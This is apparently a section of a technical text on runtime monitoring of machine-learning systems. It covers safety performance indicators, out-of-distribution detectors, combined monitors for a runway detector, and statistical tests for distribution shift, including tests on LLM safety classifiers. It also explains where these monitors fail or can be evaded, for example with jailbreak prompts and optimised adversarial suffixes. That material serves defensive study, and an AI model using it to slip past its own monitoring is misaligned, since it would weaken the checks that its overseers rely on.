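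Counting accidents reveals a false assumption only after harm has occurred. UL 4600 therefore also requires leading indicators, which measure problems that occur before an accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an example, with invented figures, of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. A safeguard must disengage the camera system if it loses track of the centre line. In the example, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests (75%), and the safety performance indicator (SPI) allows at most two failures in 10 taxi operations.

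Now suppose it fails four times in 10. That violates the SPI, and Denney and Pai combine the old and new results into an updated estimate of (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 71%. They also raise the assumed share of operations with obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes make the estimated risk of an aircraft running off the side of the runway 49% higher, although none has done so and the risk stays in the same official category.

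With so few operations, however, the SPI is noisy. If the safeguard still worked 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, there would be a 47% chance of three or more failures in 10. Denney and Pai deliberately chose a strict threshold, but an operator who investigated every violation would often find that nothing had changed.

In their example, the additional failures occur because someone has delayed the disengagement to get aircraft off the runway faster. Denney and Pai insist that the SPI must keep counting failures by the original definition, because otherwise it would hide the change it is supposed to reveal. Leveson describes an alarm that was changed in this way at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, before the gas leak of 1984. When the plant switched off the refrigeration of a toxic chemical, it raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed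 the chance of an early warning.

### Assumptions that are missing or unobservable

All these methods can miss a false assumption. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a violated SPI shows its claim to be false, but a claim can be false even when its SPI is not violated. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have an SPI. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to find the gaps. One raises an alarm when an accident happens without a warning from any SPI for a lower-level claim. This would show that the set of SPIs is incomplete, but only after an accident. They have not yet tested the idea in practice.

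A list of assumptions, like a written operational design domain, is bound to have gaps. Leveson notes that when people can't think of a plausible cause for an event, they may judge it impossible or very unlikely. They then have no reason to write down the assumption that it won't happen.

Writing an assumption down doesn't help if no observation can contradict it. Bollig describes a system that can have a hidden error and still produce exactly the same visible events as before. No monitor can detect that error, however long it runs, unless someone adds a sensor. In another of Bollig's systems, the error always becomes visible eventually, but there is no limit on how long that takes, so a monitor may detect it too late to be useful.

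An operator also cannot directly check the assumption that attackers will use only the kinds of attack in a probe's test set. Statistical checks on incoming data can sometimes reveal a new kind of attack that nobody predicted, provided the new requests differ measurably from the old ones.

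## Testing whether a single input is outside the domain

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares each new input with stored ones, so developers don't have to anticipate every kind of unfamiliar input and write a limit for it. The detector scores how familiar the input is and flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold using familiar inputs that they kept out of training, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

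Such a detector can check the inputs to a model or to another monitor. If it flags a camera image, the system can ignore the model's output for that image. If it flags a prompt, the system can treat a probe's score for that prompt as missing and run a slower monitor. The calculations resemble those of the anomaly detectors described earlier, but an alarm here means that a model's answer or a monitor's score may be unreliable, not that something dangerous is happening.

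### Scores from a classifier's output

Many detectors reuse numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

MSP = max e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in 2016, and it still competes well with more elaborate ones. The energy score uses the same logits without dividing:

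S = log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The energy is −S, so an unfamiliar input should have a low S and a high energy. The two scores can disagree, as three invented images show for a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | S |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2 | 0.94 | 6.1 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 6, 6, 2 | 0.50 | 6.7 |

MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so it can't distinguish the first image from the second, where the evidence for every class is weak. The third image might show a cat and a dog together. MSP flags it as unfamiliar, but S doesn't.

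MSP failed badly with the digit classifier that Cheng and colleagues trained, which was confident about thousands of pictures of clothing. Dividing all the logits by 3 before the softmax made the probabilities less extreme, and a cut-off of 0.6 then removed much of the clothing while keeping the performance on digits. But someone has to choose the 3 and the 0.6, and the clothing pictures were the only unfamiliar inputs in the test. They themselves cite this as an example of unprincipled data collection.

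Other scores use the activations of a late layer. One is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Another is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour,

d_k(x) = ‖h(x) − h_k‖,

where h(x) is the new input's activation vector and h_k is the k-th closest of the stored vectors from training. This score needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but the system has to search the stored vectors for every input.

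### Boxes around past activations

A box detector stores only two numbers per neuron. For neuron i, they are

mᵢ = (smallest value in the training data) − δ and Mᵢ = (largest value in the training data) + δ,

where δ is a small buffer. The detector flags an input if any neuron's value lies outside its range.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and six training images gave the activations (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (6, 7), (7, 6) and (8, 8). With δ = 0.5, a single box runs from 0.5 to 8.5 on both neurons. Much of this box is empty because the points form two groups. Cheng and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to sort the points into clusters and draw a box around each. The first box covers 0.5 to 2.5 on the first neuron and 0.5 to 3.5 on the second, and the other box covers 5.5 to 8.5 on both.

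| New input | One box | Two boxes | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 1.5) | Accepts | Accept | 0.5 |
| (2, 7) | Accepts | Flag | 4.0 |
| (9, 7) | Flags | Flag | 1.4 |

The single box accepts the input that is farthest from anything in the training data and flags one that is much closer.

By construction, a box never flags the training data, but it will flag some new inputs of the same kind. If a neuron's values for 10,000 training inputs and one new input all come from the same distribution, the new value has a 2 in 10,001 chance of being the largest or smallest. With 500 independent neurons and no buffer, about 9.5% of ordinary inputs would fall outside the box. The buffer reduces this rate. Some related detectors also allow a few neurons to fall outside their ranges without flagging the input.

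Boxes can also support the kind of proof described in the previous section. Proving a property for every possible image is usually too hard. Engineers can instead try to prove that no activations inside the box lead to an unsafe output, and use the detector to check that activations stay inside it.

### Design domain, training data and model scope

An input can fall outside the design domain, differ from the training data, or be misjudged by the model, and none of these implies the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, distinguishes them with the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. The first three rows below follow its examples.

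| Input | Inside the design domain? | Like the training data? | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese traffic sign | No | No | Probably not |
| A European sign that appears in very few training images | Yes | Barely | Perhaps not |
| A European sign that the model failed to learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| A common European sign in unusually bright light | Yes | No | Often |

Software can compare an input with the design domain and the training data, but it can't look up the correct answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its model scope. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the true one, the scope is

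D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Two models trained on the same data usually have different scopes, but an input's resemblance to the training data does not depend on the model.

The training data can also differ from the design domain more than developers expect. In one public dataset of runway images, only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images fall within the landing conditions that a later study defined as its design domain.

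### A perfect detector can still miss errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers use an input's unfamiliarity as a proxy for model error and then forget that it is only a proxy. To test how good the proxy is, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They knew which test images came from outside the original dataset, so they treated exactly those images as flagged and counted how many of the model's errors were among them.

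The tests used three image collections and two network designs. Each collection was paired with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur or altered brightness, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small alterations meant to fool the model. Testing both network designs on every set gave 54 scenarios.

With new classes, the model misclassified every flagged image, because it had no correct label to give. Even so, the perfect detector's median recall for errors was below 93%, because the model also made errors on familiar images. Recall was lower still for the altered and attacked images, and the model had classified many of the flagged images correctly. In one example, a change in brightness lowered the model's accuracy by about 13 points, but the model was still right more than 80% of the time.

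An OOD detector's recall, the share of the model's errors it catches, depends on how many test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a model is right on 95% of familiar images and wrong on all images of new classes. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it catches 100 of 595 errors, or 17%. The second mix is closer to ordinary use, so the experiments may understate the share of errors that OOD detectors miss.

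Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on the goal. A box detector clearly had the highest recall for model errors, but it was not clearly better than the others at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on the usual benchmark could therefore pick the wrong detector for catching errors.

They recommend evaluating monitors by the errors they catch, and removing misclassified training images before fitting a monitor. In the box example, suppose the model had misclassified a seventh training image with activations (5, 2). Keeping it would stretch the first box to 5.5 on the first neuron, and the detector would then accept an input at (4, 2). In their experiments, leaving out such images raised a box detector's average recall only from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%, but it takes almost no extra work.

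Unfamiliar inputs are still worth detecting even if the model might handle them well, because a safety case assumes a particular domain of use and can't guarantee safety outside it. The York review makes this point, though it also warns against equating "out of distribution" with "unsafe".

### Three monitors for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one monitor for each of these properties and ran them together. The guarded model finds the runway in images from a landing approach. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, marked something else, or drew its box too inaccurately.

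The monitors work in sequence. A design-domain check first compares the aircraft's position and tilt with fixed limits, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10°. An image check then computes brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges, as in the German drone study. It rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training. After the model has run, a box monitor checks the activations behind each runway the model detected. Dario and colleagues fitted the boxes only to correct detections.

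They simplified three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Each is a share of all n images:

- safety gain = (images on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects) / n;
- residual hazard = (images on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts) / n;
- availability cost = (images on which the model is right and the monitor rejects) / n.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, which was 20.2%. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

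| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design-domain check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image check | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but also wrongly rejected 31% of the images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the combined gain is nearly the sum of the gains from the individual monitors, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

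The result looks weaker when compared with chance. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, and the three monitors caught 48%. The model was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor. Only the box monitor was clearly better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would. The other two rejected unusual conditions, as designed, but those conditions had little to do with error in this test.

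### One monitor guarding another

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with noise, fog, blur or excessive brightness, at three levels of severity. They left the recorded positions unchanged, so the design-domain check could not detect the damage. The table shows four of the fifteen conditions, and all figures are shares of the images.

| Damage | Model wrong | Image check: errors caught | Image check: wrongly rejected | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: wrongly rejected |
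|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

Under heavy noise, the box monitor flagged only 6% of the images that the model got wrong but 46% of those it got right. It had been useful on ordinary images but was now worse than chance. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the model's internals, so anything that disturbs the model also disturbs the monitors. Another likely reason is that the box monitor examines the activations behind detected runways, so it may have nothing to examine if noise keeps the model from detecting any.

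The image check doesn't use the model, so the model's failure could not affect it. It rejected the noisy images before the model ran, so no one could rely on the absence of an alarm from the box monitor. In effect, it checked the validity of both the box monitor and the model.

The check caught every error under heavy noise because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the model got right. Under light noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the model was right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. That is reasonable if a pilot can take over, but the check also wrongly rejected 15% of undamaged images. They conclude that the combined system is not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

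The guard itself can also fail. With medium frosted blur, the image check rejected about as many images as it had without damage, and it missed most of the errors.

### Whether software can learn to detect the unknown

A detector usually learns only from familiar inputs, which limits what it can learn. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all future inputs will be unfamiliar. The unfamiliar numbers might all lie between 8 and 9, or they might all lie between 1 and 2. In the first case, the best rule flags everything from 8 to 9 and is wrong on 5% of all inputs, the familiar ones in that range. In the second case, the same rule misses every unfamiliar input and is wrong on 55%. The training data are identical in both cases, so collecting more would not help the detector choose the right rule.

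*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) examines the limits of such detection using the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. In this theory, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule in every situation under consideration. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), proves that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in certain settings. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one cause, but learning can fail even without it.

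These theorems rule out a detector that works whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, but they don't show that every detector must fail. In the example, learning becomes easy if unfamiliar numbers always lie outside the range from 0 to 10. Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they also give theoretical support for some existing methods.

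Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, where one number of training examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the number may depend on the case. Under the weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive. However, an operator who doesn't know which case applies still can't calculate in advance how many examples they need.

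### What the common scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more practical objection. A classifier only has to learn what separates its known classes, so its activations may contain nothing that would identify a new one. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their activations overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537.

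Li and colleagues estimated the best that any detector could do with a model's activations by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no such labels. Even with the activations of the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult dataset. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might do better.

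Real detectors did worse, largely because they couldn't identify which directions in the activations mattered. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that were best for detecting a given unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one dataset made the detector worse on others.

Scores based on logits have a different problem because they measure how unsure the model is about which known label to choose. A familiar photograph that shows several known objects can make the model unsure. The models tested were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, a class they had never encountered, as about familiar images. Across 14 models, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

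The same happened with text when Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92% from another. The first collection has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. By accepting them, the detectors failed to detect unfamiliar data, but they did not necessarily miss the model's errors.

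Estimating directly how common an input is among familiar data, its density, seems a more principled approach, but it has a flaw too. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have the same spread around 2. The values −2 and +2 are equally rare among familiar data, so a density score treats them alike. What matters is the ratio of the two densities,

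p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) = e^(2x − 2).

At +2 the ratio is about 7.4, and at −2 it is about 0.0025. A detector can't tell these cases apart without some information about the unfamiliar data.

Developers can supply that knowledge by adding an "anything else" class and training the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the other class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection in most tests with new classes but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes by more than 10%. A model trained this way may recognise more inputs as unfamiliar but perform worse on the harmless changes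 it encounters most often.

Models trained on much broader data reduce the problem. The York review mentions work in which CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, recognised with over 90% accuracy unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. CLIP needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but someone had to know them beforehand.

Dario and colleagues avoid part of the objection by reserving the term "OOD monitor" for checks that use only the input, not the model's internals. Their image check can therefore detect noise that doesn't show up in the model's activations. But brightness and edges indicate little about an image's content, so a picture of a motorway with ordinary lighting could pass.

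### The detector has a domain too

An OOD detector is itself fitted to data, so it can fail outside its own domain. If every monitor needs another to confirm that it still applies, the chain never ends. The York review recommends monitoring the detector's performance as well as the model's, and retraining the detector when conditions change. It also describes ways a detector can be unreliable from the start. In one comparison of 20 detection methods, incorrect labels in the training data clearly reduced performance, and the effect was hard to predict. A detector based on a very large pretrained model may have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar test examples, which would inflate its test results.

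Adding a second detector of the same kind does little to solve this, because both may fail on the same input. It helps more if each successive check is simpler and depends on fewer conditions. The runway system's image check uses only eight numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of four measures. Engineers can inspect those numbers and test the whole check with images they have damaged on purpose. Dario and colleagues add that rule-based checks of the design domain can be verified and certified. The chain of checks can then end at a component that people can test thoroughly, even if it isn't perfect. But a check simple enough to test may be too simple to detect the problem, as the frosted blur shows.

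### Predicting the violation directly

A system can also stay safe when its inputs are unfamiliar. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting violations of the safety requirement itself. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart in a simulator, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the pole stayed upright even though the cart's movements were very different from those in training, so an OOD detector would have raised false alarms.

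Their monitor predicts a vehicle's path over the next five steps and calculates a safety margin. For a small simulated car in a corridor, this is

ρ = (smallest distance to any wall) − 0.3 metres,

and a negative value means a violation. Because the prediction can be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted ρ is below an allowance C. If the car's predicted path comes within 0.8 metres of a wall, ρ is 0.5, and an allowance of 0.6 metres would trigger an alarm.

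The monitor sets C from its own past errors, so that a share 1 − δ_t of them lie below it. After each step it updates

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + 0.005 × (0.1 − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the latest known error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it didn't. An excessive error lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which tends to increase the allowance, and any other result raises it by 0.0005. Nine acceptable predictions therefore balance one bad one, and the share of bad ones settles at 10%.

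Adaptive conformal prediction guarantees that, however the inputs change, the share of predictions whose error exceeds the allowance is at most 10% plus 21/T after T steps. This limit is 20.5% after 200 steps, the longest run in the corridor, and 12.1% after 1,000. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so the bad predictions could all come at the sharp corners where they matter most.

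A larger allowance also causes more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues save the cases with large errors and train additional predictors on them. The table gives recall and then precision for three unfamiliar situations. Lidar sensors measure distances with laser beams.

| Situation | Prediction alone | With adaptive allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, five lidar beams missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
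| Corridor, noisy lidar | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race track, up to five other cars instead of one | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

When lidar beams were missing, the allowance alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from retraining on data with the beams missing. In a car that lost the beams for the first time, the monitor's recall would have been about 56%, despite the guarantee.

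Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles. A simulator can provide these. On a real landing approach, the camera model locates the runway, so a monitor that predicted the aircraft's path relative to the runway might have to rely on the output of the component it is supposed to check.

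## Detecting a shift across a stream of inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks one input at a time, so it can't detect a change that leaves each input looking ordinary. Suppose 20% of the prompts in a monitor's test data scored above 0.5, and now 35% of users' prompts do. A single prompt that scores 0.6 doesn't reveal this shift, because such prompts were always common. But among 200 prompts, the operator would expect about 40 scores above 0.5, give or take 6, and now gets about 70, which would almost never happen by chance.

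To look for such changes, an operator compares a batch of recent inputs with reference data stored from the tested context. The comparison needs no labels, but it needs many inputs, so it detects a change late. It also doesn't identify which inputs are responsible. Rerunning stored prompts, the check for model updates described earlier, doesn't detect these changes because the stored prompts stay the same when the traffic changes.

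### Comparing two samples

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per input, such as a monitor's score. Let F(x) be the share of a sample that is at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares at any x:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|.

For example, let the reference scores be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the new ones 0.15, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows four values of x.

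| x | Reference scores at or below x | New scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

No other x gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6. With five scores in each sample, chance alone produces a gap of at least 0.6 in about 36% of cases, so this gap is not evidence of a shift. With 100 scores in each sample, even a gap of 0.2 would be significant at the 5% level.

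Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares inputs described by many numbers, such as activations. It requires a measure of how similar two vectors are, usually exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference data) + (average similarity within the new data) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If all three averages are 0.8, the result is 0. If the average between the samples is 0.5 and the other two are still 0.8, the result is 0.6. To find out whether chance could explain a result, developers shuffle the vectors between the two samples many times and recalculate the result each time.

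They can also run a separate KS test on each of K numbers, requiring stronger evidence from each by using a significance level of 5%/K (the Bonferroni correction). This can miss a change in how the numbers vary together. For instance, an agent's tool calls and running times might each keep their usual range but no longer rise and fall together.

### Experiments with batches of images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise to the test images, rotated them, altered them to fool a classifier, or removed images of one class. The most sensitive method ran a KS test on each of the image classifier's ten class probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. The table gives the share of shifts it detected.

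| New images | All shifts | Small shifts | Large shifts | Only 10% of images affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 32% | 11% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% | 66% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. The last column shows a weakness of comparing whole samples, since a few strange images barely change the overall distribution. They suggest that detectors for single inputs may suit that case better.

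The test also detected a difference that was already present in the standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. This difference was harmless to the classifier, so a significant result alone is not a reason to switch a model off.

These experiments used fixed batches of images, and Rabanser and colleagues left continuous data and text to later work. Researchers have since developed tests for endless streams and tried them on safety classifiers for language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring more than the inputs. An operator could track how often a model refuses requests or users correct it, because a new model version or a changed document collection can alter the model's behaviour even if the prompts stay the same.

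### Repeated tests and false alarms

False alarms add up over repeated tests for a shift, just as they do over repeated checks on an agent. If an operator runs a test at the 5% level every day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days without a shift is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

The operator could run each daily test at the 0.05% level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm over 100 days below 5%. But a stricter test needs a larger shift or more data to raise an alarm, and the 5% limit is guaranteed only for those 100 days.

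Many detectors test again after every input, using a sliding window of the most recent scores. Successive windows overlap, so the formula above no longer applies. Developers can instead run the whole procedure on recorded streams that contain no shift and set the threshold so that few of them trigger an alarm. This controls false alarms only for streams of about the same length and kind.

### Betting against "no change"

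A betting test lets the operator check after every input for as long as the system runs. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the data have changed. For each input, the software calculates p, the share of reference scores below the new score. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth by

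1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is 1, 0 or −1. The gambler has to choose ε before learning p. Without a change, p averages 0.5, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. With ε = 1, the gambler bets on unusually high scores, and six rounds might go like this:

| Input | p | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.38 |
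| 5 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 2.85 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 3.99 |

If p then stayed at 0.9, the wealth would pass 20 at the eleventh input and trigger an alarm. The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which states that the probability of wealth from fair bets ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, 1/α is 20. If the probability were higher, a gambler could stop at 20 and leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Unlike in the daily test, the 5% covers the whole life of the system.

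The inequality limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a constant factor of 1 is fair but never increases the wealth.

### Shifts that come late

The gambler in the example slowly loses money while the inputs stay the same, because even fair bets reduce typical wealth. For instance, a gain of 40% followed by a loss of 40% leaves 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of the starting amount. Typical wealth in the example falls by about 4.4% per input. If p jumps to 0.9 at the start, wealth reaches 20 after 9 inputs. If the jump comes after 100 unchanged inputs, reaching 20 takes 23 more inputs, and if it comes after 1,000, it takes 144 more.

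In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divide a betting test's initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times. The gambler who starts just after the shift has a small share of the money but has lost none of it. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. They also prove that no test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this growth. In their experiments with 4,000 to 8,000 inputs before the shift, the new method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier betting tests.

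*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses another solution, which gives a new gambler a full unit of money at every input. The total stake then keeps growing, so false alarms are eventually certain, and the developers control the average time between them instead. For a service that runs for years, one false alarm per 20,000 inputs may be a more useful guarantee than a 5% chance of ever having one.

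### Choosing the reference data

Some betting tests rank each new score among all the scores so far. After a shift, scores from the new kind of input gradually accumulate and begin to look normal, so the evidence of a shift weakens.

A fixed reference sample avoids this, but it never represents the true distribution exactly. If p averages 0.52 because of chance error in the sample, a gambler who bets on high scores will get rich even without a shift. Shaer and colleagues (2026), whose method Liu, Prinster and Orabona improved, therefore charge a fee on every bet to cover the possible error. By one standard formula, with 500 reference scores and 95% confidence, a bet is profitable only if p differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.06. With 5,000 scores, the required difference falls to 0.02.

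The reference data also have to come from the tested context. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that a betting test that looks only for change within a stream can't detect a harmful shift present from the start. An operator who collects the reference data in the first week of use therefore can't use this test to detect a launch in the wrong setting.

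### Four safety classifiers and five shifts

Leong, whose token-limit experiment appeared earlier, also tested shift detection on classifiers that rate prompts as safe or unsafe. Two were small models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were much larger, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections:

- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased;
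- prompts that mix languages;
- harmful requests inside long conversations;
- real prompts that people had used to get around safety training;
- harmful prompts with an automatically optimised suffix.

A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. With 20 random seeds per combination, this made 800 cells. Leong counted a detection only if the test raised an alarm after the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The test succeeded in 694 cells, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the alarm came 39.7 inputs after the shift on average, when about 40% of the window came from after the shift. The test eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, but in the other 106 cells it did so too early or also raised one on the unshifted stream.

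The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Detecting the suffixes from Llama Guard's scores took 28 inputs, while detecting the mixed languages took 94. For DeBERTa, the suffixes took the longest to detect, at 37 inputs. An operator therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will hold for another.

Leong constructed drastic shifts, in which the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. Such a shift would make a classifier's scores jump even if it judged every prompt correctly. The study measured whether the test detects a change in scores, not whether the classifier had lost accuracy. The software also cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long conversations before a classifier scored them.

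Smaller changes were harder to detect. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the KS test needed about 20% of the traffic to change before it detected at least 80% of the shifts. CUSUM, the cumulative sum described earlier, reached the same detection rate with 4% changed, but took about 930 inputs. The simulation started every detector when the shift began, so a detector that had already been running might behave differently.

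### False alarms on mixed traffic

Leong's harmless prompts had all come from one collection, whereas real users write code, stories and long conversations. Leong therefore assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and ran the KS test on DeBERTa's scores. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although DeBERTa classified none of the prompts as harmful. When Leong reset the threshold using a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. CUSUM's results are unclear, because it raised alarms on nearly every stream in one run and was almost unaffected in another.

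The order of the prompts matters too. If one user sends fifty poems in a row, poems make up half of a 100-prompt window, even if they are rare overall. Leong suggests sampling from separate sessions, which may reduce this effect. Betting tests have the same problem because their guarantee assumes that unchanged inputs behave like independent draws.

### The KS test against betting tests

Leong also tried a betting test that keeps 50 gamblers active and starts a new one at every input. It needed no separate threshold for each classifier and raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS test. But Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores that served as the reference, which made false alarms less likely than they would be in use. The test was less sensitive for the large classifiers. When the share of changed prompts rose gradually to 20%, it detected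 13% of the shifts in Llama Guard's scores, while the KS test detected 97%.

When Leong gave the KS test and a second betting test, with a single gambler, the same reference of 500 scores, the KS test detected weak shifts faster. With 30% of prompts changed, both tests detected all ten shifts, but the KS test needed 72 inputs on average and the betting test needed 123. Leong had earlier claimed that the betting test was better at detecting weak shifts, because it detected all ten and the KS test only four, but withdrew the claim because the KS test had a reference of only 100 scores in that comparison.

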